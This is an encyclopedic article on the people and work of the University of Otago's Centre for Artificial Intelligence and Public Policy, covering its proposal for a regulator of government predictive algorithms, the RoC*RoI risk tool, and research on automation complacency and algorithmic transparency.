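# The people of the University of Otago's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy

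## The people, their posts and the three Otago bodies they worked in

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy (CAIPP) is a research centre at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. It studies the policy, regulation, ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), in New Zealand and abroad. The university set it up in 2018 with two heads, the lawyer Colin Gavaghan and the philosopher James Maclaurin. The computer scientist Alistair Knott was a founding member. The three men already ran a research project on AI and law, announced in January 2017. John Zerilli (philosophy, cognitive science and law) and Joy Liddicoat (human rights and privacy law) also worked on that project.

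The group worked in three Otago bodies with overlapping names and members. The oldest is the New Zealand Law Foundation Centre for Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies (the Emerging Technologies Centre), a standing centre in the Faculty of Law. "Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand" (the AI and Law project) had a fixed grant and term. CAIPP came last and drew on both. Gavaghan led or co-led all three, which makes them easy to confuse.

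### The Emerging Technologies Centre

The New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust that supports legal research and education, endowed the post of director. The director also holds the Law Foundation Chair, a professorship in the Faculty of Law. The chair is part of Otago's Leading Thinkers Initiative, which the university dates to 2003. The government had offered universities and other tertiary institutions matching money from a $25 million pool for large investments, and Otago chose to spend its share on scholars rather than buildings. In the end, the initiative produced 27 chairs and projects.

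Gavaghan was the first holder of the chair, from 2010 to 2022. Some accounts say he started in 2009, but they probably refer to his move to New Zealand from Glasgow, which the University of Otago dates to that year in its biographies of CAIPP's members.

The centre has always studied other subjects besides AI. It grew out of the Human Genome Research Project, an earlier study with Law Foundation funding, and the University of Otago's *Welcome to the NZLF Centre for Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies* lists nanotechnology, alternative bioenergy and robotics alongside AI and cognitive science. The student dissertations in the University of Otago's *Our people* cover a similar range, including several on gene editing and embryo research, one from 2013 on using brain scans to predict dangerousness, and one from 2017 on robot law.

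### The AI and Law project

The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Major new study to tackle artificial intelligence law and policy* (2017) puts the project's grant at $400,000 and its term at three years, and the University of Otago gave the same figures. The money came from the Foundation's Information Law and Policy Project, a $2 million fund for work on data, information technology and cyber-security. This was the fourth study the fund approved.

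Gavaghan led the team. Maclaurin contributed expertise in ethics and the philosophy of science, and Knott in AI. The plan allowed for two more researchers. Zerilli became the project's postdoctoral fellow, in the Department of Philosophy. The University of Otago's *Project Personnel* lists Liddicoat as an assistant research fellow who was also vice president of InternetNZ, the non-profit that manages the .nz internet domain.

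At the start, Gavaghan named four themes: responsibility and culpability, transparency and scrutiny, the displacement of workers, and "machine morality". His leading example was PredPol, software that American police forces use to forecast where and when crime will happen. He said such tools have "a veneer of objectivity" because people assume that a machine cannot be biased, even though humans set its parameters. If the maker keeps those parameters secret, a person harmed by a decision has little basis for challenging it.

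In practice the team narrowed this down to two phases. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) explain in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* that Phase 1 dealt with government departments and Phase 2 with employment. Machine morality had no phase of its own. The team started with government even though, if anything, they thought rules for Google and Facebook were more urgent. Those rules would need long international negotiations, whereas a small country could put its own departments in order fairly quickly. It could also learn from the exercise, because companies and governments build their models with much the same techniques.

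The three-year project took more than four years from its announcement to its last report. In its press list, the New Zealand Law Foundation still describes Gavaghan as the project's principal investigator beside an article from August 2020. The last report, from Phase 2, was on jobs and came out in May 2021.

### What the team meant by a predictive model

In Phase 1, Gavaghan and his co-authors wrote about predictive models rather than AI in general, because courts and regulators have to know which systems a rule covers and nobody has defined artificial intelligence precisely enough to tell them. A predictive model is a tool that estimates an unknown fact (the outcome variable) from known ones (the input variables). Developers build it using a training set of cases where both are known.

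Their example is height and weight. Suppose an agency can easily find out how tall people are but not how heavy they are. It begins by measuring both in a sample of people. On a graph, with height along the bottom and weight up the side, each person is a dot, and the dots form a loose, rising cloud: taller people tend to weigh more, but plenty of other things affect weight too, and statisticians lump these together as noise. Linear regression, a method from the early nineteenth century, then finds the straight line that fits the dots with the least error. The line has the form

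weight = *a* + *b* × height,

and training the model means finding the values of *a* and *b* that keep the error smallest. After that the agency needs only a person's height. It reads the weight off the line, even for a height that nobody in the sample had. For any one person the guess may be well off, and the line need not pass through a single one of the dots it came from.

The unknown fact can be anything that the agency cannot measure directly. Often it lies in the future, which raises the stakes. The same report has a toy model for prisoners who seek bail. The model is a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the prisoner behaved well in prison. If not, the model predicts a new offence. If so, the second question is whether the original offence was violent, and the model predicts a new offence if it was and none if it was not. A real tree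 has many more questions, which creates a risk of overfitting. With enough branches, a tree can describe the prisoners in the training set perfectly and still predict poorly for new ones.

Predictive models are old by this definition, which covers insurers' mortality tables and RoC*RoI, a tool that New Zealand's criminal justice system had used for two decades by 2019. The team saw their age as an advantage, because rules and conventions for older statistical tools might also apply to newer ones. They also conceded that systems outside the definition raise some of the same ethical problems.

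### From the project to CAIPP

In April 2018 members of the project publicly called for an agency to oversee the government's predictive tools. On 2 May Clare Curran, the minister for government digital services, responded to a new report on AI in New Zealand by promising an ethical framework. As a first step, she said she would formalise the government's relationship with Otago, naming its Emerging Technologies Centre. The University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018) announced CAIPP five days later, after further talks with central government and an agreement in principle. CAIPP was to bring together the Emerging Technologies Centre, the AI and Law project and a discussion group on AI and society. The university has since listed Curran's statement among CAIPP's outputs as one about "the new centre", although CAIPP did not yet exist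 when she made it.

The launch seems to have taken place later the same month. Gibb reported on it for the local newspaper in *Call to heed concerns over AI technology*, which dates the government's announcement to "early this month". That points to May rather than June, though press coverage continued into June. At the launch, Curran spoke of an "urgent need for an action plan". Gavaghan was concerned about public trust. Predictive tools had recently caused controversy at the Accident Compensation Corporation (the state accident insurer), Immigration New Zealand and the Ministry of Social Development, and he feared that people would reject all such systems, including useful ones, unless someone dealt with bias and transparency first.

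Maclaurin gave a more practical reason in the University of Otago's *AI rules and realities*, saying that people in government departments kept signalling that they wanted the country to get this right. A memorandum of understanding gave the centre a formal channel to them. *New Zealand's AI Landscape*, a DX Talks podcast episode with Maclaurin, says the memorandum was with the Department of Internal Affairs and that Maclaurin was a signatory. Unlike the two older bodies, CAIPP has no evident funder of its own. The Law Foundation paid for a chair in one case and a project in the other, while CAIPP appears to have relied mainly on the time of academics paid by their own departments.

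Of CAIPP's three founders, only Maclaurin still holds an Otago title, as emeritus professor. Gavaghan is at Bristol. Knott is in Wellington, where the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) described him as a professor of artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington. He was still publishing there in March 2026, when he co-wrote *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026). The table's years for everyone but Gavaghan come from dated announcements, talks and workshops, so the actual periods may be longer.

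| Person | Discipline | Post at Otago | Years at Otago | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Gavaghan | Law | Law Foundation Chair; director of the Emerging Technologies Centre; co-director of CAIPP | 2010–2022 | Professor of Digital Futures, University of Bristol |
| James Maclaurin | Philosophy | Professor of Philosophy; co-director, then director, of CAIPP | By 2017; emeritus since November 2023 | Emeritus Professor, Otago; director of CAIPP |
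| Alistair Knott | Computer science | Associate Professor; founding member of CAIPP | By 2017, until his move to Wellington | Professor, Victoria University of Wellington |
| John Zerilli | Philosophy, cognitive science and law | Postdoctoral fellow, AI and Law project | At least 2017–2019 | Not given on the project's pages |
| Joy Liddicoat | Human rights and privacy law | Assistant research fellow, AI and Law project | At least 2018–2019 | Not given on the project's pages |

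### The steering committee

Gavaghan and Knott remain on CAIPP's steering committee, although both have moved. The other five members broaden its expertise. David Eyers, a computer scientist, works on making software accountable, for instance by equipping existing programs with tools that track where personal data came from and where it goes. Brendan McCane, also a computer scientist, has worked on machine learning for 25 years. He counts as the group's optimist, though he too wants AI systems open to inspection so that outsiders can find their faults. Lisa Ellis is a political philosopher of the environment who has written with Maclaurin on emissions from tourist flights.

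Emily Keddell and Tim Dare both study predictive models in child protection, but they take different positions on them. *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a case study from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), recounts how the New Zealand government, in a paper, classed 15 per cent of the country's children, some 163,000, as potentially vulnerable and complained that help reached families too late. In a White Paper that followed in 2012, the government announced that it was developing a tool with the University of Auckland to predict which children were at risk.

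Keddell, a professor of social work at Otago and a former child protection worker, has criticised the idea since at least 2015, when she asked in the title of an article whether such modelling was "child abuse prevention or neo-liberal tool". Supporters of risk scores point out that social workers have biases too, and that a model with hundreds of variables may judge better. Keddell replies that "algorithms are only as good as the data fed into them". If the records already over-represent some groups, the model will overestimate their risk, and the state may then curtail their rights because of an inaccurate score. But parents can do children real harm, and she allows that a score might aid a social worker's judgement so long as it does not dictate the decision.

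The Ministry of Social Development employs Dare, a University of Auckland philosopher and former lawyer, to advise on data ethics and to design the reviews that proposed uses of clients' data must pass. He has reviewed predictive risk tools in New Zealand and the United States. A good reviewer would have to ask Keddell's questions about accuracy and bias, but would be assessing a tool that the agency already wants. A critic can also ask whether the agency should want such a tool at all. The project team consulted both Dare and Keddell and thanked them for comments on drafts of the 2019 report.

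### CAIPP since 2023

Maclaurin now appears as CAIPP's only director. The University Council gave him emeritus status on 14 November 2023, according to the University of Otago's *Emeritus Professors*. Universities usually confer that title on professors who retire, so he has very probably left his salaried post, although the university does not say that he retired. He has remained active in the subject as an emeritus professor. He addressed about 100 people at a business summit in Dunedin, where the Otago Daily Times' *Firms need to discuss AI* still called him co-director, and he represented CAIPP on a panel in Queenstown, as the University of Otago reported.

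Research under the centre's name is harder to find. The newest entries in its list of outputs date from 2023: a talk by Maclaurin to members of Parliament in June on data governance and ChatGPT, an international report in July with Knott as first author and Eyers as a co-author, and the appointment of Maclaurin and Knott to a government panel on AI in health. The list may be out of date, and members also publish through their own departments. Still, the centre produced two large reports and a book between 2019 and 2021, and in the three years since 2023 there is little public sign of its work beyond its director's speaking engagements.

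### The Law Foundation Chair after Gavaghan

The Emerging Technologies Centre also lost its leader, and Gavaghan's chair stayed empty for longer, from 2022 until 2026. The University of Otago advertised it in July 2025, in *New Zealand Law Foundation Chair in Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies* (2025), as a permanent full-time post closing on 10 August. By November the New Zealand Law Foundation had announced an appointment in *New LF Chair in Emerging Technologies* (2025). The new professor is Mariela de Amstalden, a Swiss-trained lawyer who had taught at Birmingham and Exeter and held visiting fellowships at Cambridge and Oxford.

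She was due to start in June 2026 and appears to have done so, because the University of Otago states on her staff page that she "holds" the chair and refers to the time before she joined. The centre's staff list still shows the director's post as vacant. She mainly researches international law, intellectual property, engineering biology and robotics, and her recent work covers cultured meat and the governance of drones. She offers to supervise students on AI, but she does not list government algorithms, the subject that brought Gavaghan together with Maclaurin and Knott, among her research interests. She will first teach the faculty's paper on law and emerging technologies in July 2027.

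## Law: Colin Gavaghan, Joy Liddicoat and the proposal for a regulator of government algorithms

Colin Gavaghan came to AI from medical law. His book *Defending the Genetic Supermarket* (2007) is about testing and selecting embryos. By 2019 he was deputy chair of the Advisory Committee on Assisted Reproductive Technology, which develops New Zealand's policy on fertility treatment. According to the University of Otago's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019), he had also advised members of parliament on draft legislation and given expert evidence in Lecretia Seales's High Court case on assisted dying.

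In 2011 Gavaghan and Jennifer Moore studied how New Zealand regulates nanomaterials, substances with structures a few billionths of a metre across. One difficulty was deciding when a familiar substance in a new form counts as new. Another was what they called a third-level regulatory gap, where even comprehensive rules protect nobody because no one monitors and enforces them. Both problems come up again in the work on algorithms.

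Joy Liddicoat had a background in human rights, and her research dealt with privacy, freedom of expression and women's rights on the internet. She had been a Human Rights Commissioner and had worked at the office of the Privacy Commissioner, so she had inside knowledge of two of the agencies that might have overseen algorithms.

Gavaghan, Liddicoat and their three co-authors did not sign individual chapters of the 2019 report, so any link between a passage and one of them is inferred from their other work. Zerilli, one of the co-authors, is also a lawyer, so even the legal passages may not be by Gavaghan or Liddicoat.

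### The call for an oversight agency, April 2018

The proposal for a regulator began with a dispute about immigration. In April 2018 the immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, suspended a tool that predicted the harm and cost of letting a particular overstayer remain in the country. His officials had been developing it for 18 months, but he had only just learned of it. They denied that it relied on ethnic profiling, and the public heard that it was "just an Excel spreadsheet". *Where did it algo wrong?* pointed out that many algorithms run in Excel, and asked which algorithm this was, what data it used and what its margin of error was. The byline lists Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli after the word "with", so the main writer was someone else, very probably Gavaghan.

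They proposed an agency that would publish a complete list of the predictive tools used by publicly funded bodies, with the inputs, outputs and learning technique of each. It would also report how often each tool's predictions were correct, whether the tool was biased against particular groups, whether it could explain its decisions, and how staff learned to use it. Statistics New Zealand or the Department of Internal Affairs could host the agency. At this stage they had in mind a body that would publish and advise, and did not mention a power to refuse a tool.

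Those two departments answered part of the question that October, when they published a stocktake of 32 algorithms in 14 agencies. Its tone was reassuring, but it also recorded inconsistent practices and little if any consultation with the Māori affected by the tools.

### Choosing what to regulate

The team published its own report in May 2019. By then the Law Foundation put its grant at $432,217, a little more than it had announced in 2017.

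New Zealand's AI Forum had defined AI as "advanced digital technologies" that do things that would require intelligence if a person did them. Gavaghan and colleagues thought this definition was good enough for public debate but not for a statute, because it is unclear what counts as advanced. A pocket calculator, for example, might count as advanced because few people could explain how it works, but hardly anyone would want an AI law to cover it.

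They drew on the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's warning that the more precisely a rule describes a technology, the sooner the description becomes outdated. Even when the description stays accurate, people can use the technology in ways the drafters never considered. The term "predictive model" remains useful as techniques change, because old and new techniques raise the same questions about error, bias, explanation and the staff who rely on them.

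It works less well when a tool's use changes, as one of the team's own examples shows. The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool is a checkbox form that New Zealand police introduced in 2007. Whoever fills it in adds up the answers to get a risk score. People devised the form without training data, so it is not a predictive model. An external reviewer found it reliable for managing young offenders' cases. Then, before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using the score to help pick young offenders for boot camps. The form leaves out ethnicity, but several questions act as stand-ins for it, and others concern the behaviour of a young person's family and friends.

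A law confined to predictive models would not cover this tool. The team concluded that some rules should instead depend on how a tool is used and what harm it could do, and it wanted the regulator it proposed to examine new uses of old tools as well as new tools.

### Why individual rights were not enough

New Zealanders already had several legal rights to use against a bad algorithmic decision. Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 lets people ask a government agency for written reasons for a decision, and the High Court has held that these reasons must make sense to a reviewing body and to those with an interest in the decision. The Privacy Act gives people access to information about themselves in a form they can understand. In 2018 a tribunal applied this rule to the case of a Dr Naidu, who had applied for specialist medical training and received a sheet of coded scores, and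 ordered the college to supply the key. The Human Rights Act forbids discrimination, including indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

Gavaghan and colleagues wanted to keep these rights and strengthen some, but objected to relying on them. A person must first find out that an algorithm played a part, and then have the time, money and expertise to contest the result. Even a justified complaint may fail. In 2010 the Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer of data from a debt collector to a credit reporter breached the Act's accuracy principle. But the complainant could not show that the breach had harmed her, and in most cases the Act requires both a breach and harm.

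Harms to groups are even harder to catch this way. A person turned down by an agency cannot tell from one refusal that error rates differ between Māori and everyone else, because the difference shows up only across thousands of decisions. Courts cannot easily make up for this, because they must wait for someone to bring a case, they decide each case on its facts, and a small country produces few test cases.

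Public law also requires ministers and office-holders to exercise the discretion Parliament gives them. An official who rubber-stamps a model's output may be delegating the decision unlawfully, and the risk grows as tools improve, because people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. Agencies that want to hand over such a decision need Parliament's authority. This argument could be Gavaghan's or Zerilli's.

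### Why a new regulator

One of the team's own nine tests for good regulation, parsimony, counted against creating a new body, because it required making full use of existing laws and avoiding overlapping regimes. A House of Lords committee had concluded in 2018 that Britain's existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI. In New Zealand the obvious candidates were the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, with Statistics New Zealand as a possible third.

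Gavaghan and colleagues saw three obstacles. The first, which they called diffuseness, was that an agency with a new tool would have to deal with each body separately. The second was capacity, because the work could be a heavy extra burden. The third was expertise, because they doubted that any of these bodies could test a model's accuracy or check it for bias.

Expertise is the strongest of these arguments, and Liddicoat had worked in two of the bodies concerned. More money would solve the capacity problem. A new regulator would not by itself stop oversight from being diffuse, because the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission would keep their powers. The team accepted that the government could instead give an existing organisation the job and a bigger budget. The government had taken this approach in another field when it made the online safety group Netsafe the first stop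 for complaints about harmful digital communications.

Gavaghan's earlier work shows most clearly in the team's models for the regulator. The statute that established the committee on assisted reproduction reserves places for experts in science, ethics, law and Māori customary values, and for people who can speak for consumers and children. The team suggested a similar mix for the algorithm regulator, including computer scientists, data analysts and people who could speak for those most at risk from bad decisions. Gavaghan, the committee's deputy chair, is the likeliest source of the idea.

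The team also looked at how New Zealand regulates medicines and hazardous substances. Nobody may market a new medicine until officials have assessed its safety, quality and efficacy and the minister has consented. Manufacturers must then report serious side effects. Under the hazardous substances law, a substance that falls below set levels of flammability, toxicity and other hazardous properties is exempt, while anything above them needs approval, which may come with conditions.

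The team saw some merit in the threshold approach, which would leave harmless tools alone and save the regulator's time for dangerous ones. A biased risk score can keep someone in prison or help to take a child from a family, though the team conceded that it is not dangerous in the way a poison is. Its members also quoted Gavaghan and Moore's warning about rules that nobody enforces.

### The eight steps

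The process starts inside the agency, with a questionnaire. The Ministry of Social Development had developed one with Tim Dare, called the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework (PHRaE). It asks a project's staff what they intend, who will gain or lose, where the data comes from, and whether the plan would discriminate against anyone. Gavaghan and colleagues liked it because it comes early, when a team can still design a problem out, and because it leaves a record. On its own it was not enough. Some harms appear only once a tool is in use, and the public cannot see the answers. They outlined one way to combine it with outside oversight:

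1. An agency that wants to build or buy a tool, or to use an old one for a new purpose, puts its plan through a questionnaire like the PHRaE.
2. This produces a report on accuracy, privacy, human rights and transparency.
3. If the agency's internal reviewers are not satisfied, staff revise the plan and resubmit it.
4. Once they are satisfied, the agency sends a report to the regulator, with an accuracy rating.
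5. If the regulator finds no new risks, or thinks that the agency has them in hand, it takes no further steps.
6. Otherwise it can demand more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission.
7. The regulator keeps a register of uses. Agencies go on assessing their tools and report back every year or every three years.
8. The regulator publishes an annual report with each tool's inputs and outputs, except where this would help people to game the tool.

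The power to refuse goes well beyond the 2018 proposal, and the team said it preferred a "hard-edged" regulator. But it formally recommended only that the government "consider" an agency, and it left the agency's form open. The University of Otago told the press simply that the report recommended a new, independent regulator.

### RoC*RoI as a test case

The team did not apply these steps to a real tool, but it described one, RoC*RoI, in enough detail for someone to do so. The name stands for "risk of re-conviction × risk of re-imprisonment". Psychologists at the Department of Justice led its development in the mid-1990s. It uses logistic regression, a version of the straight-line method for yes-or-no outcomes. The inputs are facts that an offender cannot easily change, such as sex, any offence before the age of 13, the number of past sentences and the time between the last two. Judges and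 the Parole Board have received the scores in reports, and the scores have also helped to determine who can join a rehabilitation programme.

The team thought that covering existing tools would be manageable because there were so few. If the Department of Corrections had to submit RoC*RoI to the regulator, in steps 1 and 2 it would state the purpose of the score and measure its accuracy. A common measure of accuracy runs from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, and many fields accept 0.7. Gavaghan and colleagues warned against a single threshold for every use. RoC*RoI shows why, because an error that gives someone an unneeded place on a programme does far less harm than one that delays a prisoner's release.

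Discrimination would take the most work. RoC*RoI originally included ethnicity. In 2003 the department found that, by recalibrating the other variables, it could set the effect of ethnicity to zero without losing accuracy. The state may limit the right to freedom from discrimination only where it can justify the limit, and it could hardly justify using a variable that did not improve accuracy. The formula still uses sex and age, which are also protected grounds, so the department would have to show that it needed them.

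Indirect discrimination would remain. Emily Keddell has argued that "literally every other variable", from age at first offence to number of convictions, marks out too many Māori as high risk. Any past bias in policing or sentencing would carry over into the score.

At steps 5 and 6 the regulator might well ask for separate error rates for Māori and for the rules on overriding a score. In 2009 the department said that staff could override a score if they had other information pointing to a high risk. Someone filed an official information request for the details in November 2018, but no answer had appeared when the team finished its report. A regulator could have insisted on an answer, and could also have asked whether staff may override a score downwards. In a 2007 case involving RoC*RoI, the Court of Appeal imagined an offender left tetraplegic by an accident, whose real risk would be far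 lower than any statistical estimate.

The last two steps would be easy. Offenders can improve their scores only by committing fewer offences, so publication is safe, and the team printed the full list of variables in an appendix. The regulator's decision at step 5 is the difficult part, because there are several statistical definitions of fairness and a model usually cannot satisfy all of them at once. The eight steps require the regulator to choose between these definitions but don't include a rule for choosing.

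### Reactions in 2019

The Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence* collected three responses from other universities. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at Canterbury, welcomed the report's survey of the existing rules and hoped it would lead to teaching about algorithms from primary school onwards. Benjamin Liu, a commercial lawyer at Auckland, found the report timely but did not want readers to forget the benefits of AI. He cited police in New Delhi, who had used facial recognition to recover 3,000 missing children in four days.

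David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought the report understated the risks. He believed that only open, well-designed trials could show whether a tool works, not inspection and checks against rules. He too wanted something like a medicines agency, but one that would require proof from independent studies and could stop a tool already in use.

This criticism of the eight steps is fair, because the agency supplies the accuracy rating for its own tool. Elsewhere in the report, the team suggested that a regulator's experts could validate accuracy. But it copied the approval stage of medicines regulation without the trials that make approval valuable.

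### The Algorithm Charter and the 2026 whitepaper

In 2020 the government launched the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary commitment by agencies to be open about their algorithms, keep people in charge of them, and work with Māori and other communities they affect. The minister, James Shaw, called it a world first. Bocacao and colleagues agree, since only Canada had anything comparable, but conclude that the charter lacked specifics and enforcement.

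Their evidence is fairly damning. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter after its first year and raised the idea of an oversight body, but there is no public sign that the government considered one. An impact assessment toolkit followed in December 2023, much like a PHRaE for the whole public service, but no agency has published a completed assessment. A search of the signatories' websites, done for the whitepaper in December 2025, found that only the Ministry of Justice had published a list of its algorithms. The government has promised a central register by 2027, an idea the whitepaper traces to the 2019 report. New Zealand therefore has an optional version of the first two of the eight steps and a promise of part of the seventh.

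In the whitepaper, Bocacao and colleagues argue that existing law is enough for government systems and that agencies mainly need clearer guidance. They do not repeat the call for a regulator. They rely largely on section 23 of the Official Information Act, which they read as requiring an agency to give its actual reasoning for a decision, not an approximate account after the event. On this reading, an agency cannot leave a decision about a person to a model it cannot faithfully explain. The Ombudsman can investigate most government decisions as unlawful, unreasonable, discriminatory or wrong. The Privacy Act 2020 treats a prediction about someone as personal information, a point the 2019 team had doubts about. For clearer guidance, Bocacao and colleagues propose a single AI manual, similar to the government's information security manual, with a certification system.

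Their reading of section 23 is stricter than the team's was in 2019, when Gavaghan and colleagues thought an agency could pair a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it and supplies the explanations. Such explanations only approximate how the complex model works, so they would probably fail the later test.

Knott's name is on both documents, but this is weak evidence that he has changed his mind about a regulator, because the whitepaper is written in the first person and summarises Bocacao's master's thesis. The two documents are also closer on the law than they look. The 2019 team knew that the rights existed but objected that individuals would have to enforce them, as they still must. Someone has to suspect a mistake before asking for reasons or going to the Ombudsman, and the reasons for one decision don't show error rates across groups.

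The Ombudsman is a better candidate than the bodies the team considered in 2019, though the same doubts about capacity and technical expertise apply. Bocacao and colleagues also rely on agencies' concern for their reputations, because an agency missing from a public register will look badly run. But agencies that signed the Charter already had their reputations at stake, and they published almost nothing. On this evidence, the 2019 argument for a body with its own powers still holds.

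Gavaghan later sat on the Digital Council, which advised the New Zealand government on digital technology, and on an expert panel that advises the police on new technologies. The council produced a report on automated decision-making, but according to Bocacao and colleagues, the report was shelved and the council dissolved.

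## Philosophy: James Maclaurin and John Zerilli on human control, transparency and work

The team's objection to officials who rubber-stamp a model's output is based partly on psychological evidence. James Maclaurin and John Zerilli, the project's philosophers, set out that evidence with Knott and Gavaghan in a 2019 paper. In a companion paper, the same four asked how much explanation people should expect when an algorithm decides something about them. Zerilli was first author of both.

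Maclaurin began as a philosopher of biology. His doctoral thesis at the Australian National University was on the metaphysics of biodiversity, and in *What Is Biodiversity?* (2008) he and Kim Sterelny examined what ecologists and conservationists mean by the word. He also applied evolutionary ideas to economics, to the philosophy of time and, with computer scientists, to programs that search for solutions by imitating natural selection. The University of Otago's list of his publications turns towards public policy from about 2016, starting with a study of a tobacco industry campaign against plain packaging. Later work covers pest control, aviation emissions and AI.

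According to his King's College London staff profile, Zerilli started as a judicial clerk, spent three years as a lawyer and joined the Sydney bar in 2011. He then changed careers and took a PhD in cognitive science and philosophy. He names Daniel Dennett and Maclaurin's co-author Sterelny among his main influences. Dennett's account of how people explain behaviour is central to the paper on transparency.

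### Why supervisors stop checking

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* draws on decades of research into pilots, ships' crews, drivers and plant operators. Automation has turned many of them from operators into supervisors. The control problem is that people who supervise a mostly reliable system tend to trust it too much and stop checking it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. She wrote that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator, who is left with the tasks the designers could not automate.

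Zerilli and his co-authors divide the problem into four parts:

- **Capacity.** A supervisor may be unable to judge the output at all. In high-frequency trading, many more trades go through in the time it takes to diagnose a fault.
- **Attention.** Even a motivated person cannot watch a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
- **Attitude.** A supervisor who has seen a system work well comes to assume that it always will.
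- **Currency.** Skills fade without practice, so a former expert may no longer be one when the system fails.

They concentrate on attitude and distinguish two failings. The slides for a May 2019 talk to in-house lawyers, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem*, define both. In automation complacency, the operator assumes that the system is infallible and stops monitoring it. In automation bias, the operator ignores other sources of information, including the evidence of their own senses.

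The authors ran no experiments themselves, but the research they review is fairly consistent. Experts are as prone to complacency as novices, and long practice does not remove it. Adding a second supervisor does not help, because people make less effort when they share a task. Operators with other work to do neglect the automated part, but only if they think it is reliable. When researchers made the automation less reliable, operators noticed more of its failures.

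The evidence about algorithms that judge people is thinner. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection workers were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match a model's. In Washington, D.C., a risk assessment system was in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, apparently because people assumed that someone had validated it. The authors see no reason to expect less complacency in these settings than in a cockpit. There may well be more, because a pilot who trusts a faulty instrument will probably find out, while a judge who detains someone because of a wrong risk score never learns that the person would not have reoffended.

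### When to keep a human in the loop

Zerilli and his co-authors do not think anyone can cure this tendency, so they look for ways to design around it. An agency can wait until a tool is good enough to work alone. It can split a decision into parts, automate only those that a machine does extremely well, and leave people with work that keeps them engaged. Or it can use a tool so obviously fallible that nobody will trust it blindly. Such a tool may still be useful if it can find patterns in more records than a person could read. Their example is software that predicts reoffending, and they warn that complacency may return as the software improves.

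Having a person check automated decisions may achieve little. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. A confident reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but also overturns 60 of the right answers. The number of correct decisions is then 900 + 40 − 60 = 880, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. A complacent reviewer who corrects 5 errors and changes nothing else raises accuracy only to 90.5%. The agency can still say that a person looked at every claim, although 95 errors got through. In the 2019 government report, the team used the term "regulatory placebos" for safeguards that reassure people without making them safer.

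Interference does more damage as tools improve. Suppose the confident reviewer now checks a tool that gets 990 of 1,000 claims right, and still corrects 40% of errors and overturns one in 15 right answers. The reviewer corrects 4 errors and spoils 66 right answers, so accuracy falls from 99% to 92.8%. Zerilli and his co-authors would therefore bar people from interfering with the parts of a decision that a machine does best. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If the 40 errors corrected in the earlier example were wrongly refused benefits and the 60 new ones were small overpayments, an agency could reasonably prefer the confident reviewer.

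The paper's weakest point is its threshold for letting a tool work alone, which the authors describe as both "near perfect" and "better than human", as if these were the same. In one of their own examples, software predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of legal experts, so it did better than the humans but was still wrong a quarter of the time. If everyone defers to such a tool, results improve on average, but nobody catches the remaining errors, which may fall mostly on one group of people.

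Their case study avoids most of this difficulty. The Accident Compensation Corporation handles about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was planning a system, built with data from 12 million past claims, to approve simple claims automatically. The system first checks that the form is complete and then looks for words that identify the type of accident. A statistical model estimates the probability that the claim should be accepted. The system approves claims above a set score automatically, and a second model picks out low-complexity claims from the rest. Staff handle the remaining claims.

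The system cannot decline a claim, so it cannot make the mistake that would hurt a claimant most. Staff do only the work it cannot do. A subtler risk remains, because staff know that the system has not passed the claims they review and may hold that against the claimant.

Zerilli later returned to the subject for the British public sector in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci 2024). He and his co-authors searched for reviews of research on AI in government and narrowed 514 records to 35 systematic reviews, few of which dealt with automation bias. The evidence they found complicates the 2019 account. Some officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected, rather than trusting it blindly. In simulated trials, warning judges that a risk tool was not very accurate seemed to reduce their reliance on it, contrary to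 the doubts about warnings in the 2019 account. Making officials answerable for their decisions also seems to help. Designs that force users to pay attention may reduce over-reliance too, but users tend to dislike them.

The guide's closing checklist for buyers of AI systems repeats the six design principles of the 2019 paper almost unchanged. One of them, complementarity, is hard to reconcile with the guide's legal advice. Zerilli and colleagues repeat the 2019 report's warning about unlawful delegation, but they also want to stop officials from interfering with the automated part of the work. An agency could follow both pieces of advice only if that part involves no discretion or the legislature has authorised the arrangement.

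### How much explanation people should get

Supervisors could check a tool more easily if they knew why it reached a result, and many regulators have asked for tools that can provide explanations. In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be used unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For some purposes, the committee would have accepted less accurate systems to get such explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) support a right to an explanation but think that demands like the committee's hold machines to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

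Their argument starts with how well people can explain their own decisions. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression and then find respectable reasons for it. Judges give reasons, but appeal courts seldom disturb a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and a judge who weighs several factors when sentencing cannot say how the brain produced those weights. Research suggests that pretrial publicity sways judges much as it sways jurors. So when a court or an agency gives reasons, it offers a justification, which may or may not describe the decision-maker's actual thinking.

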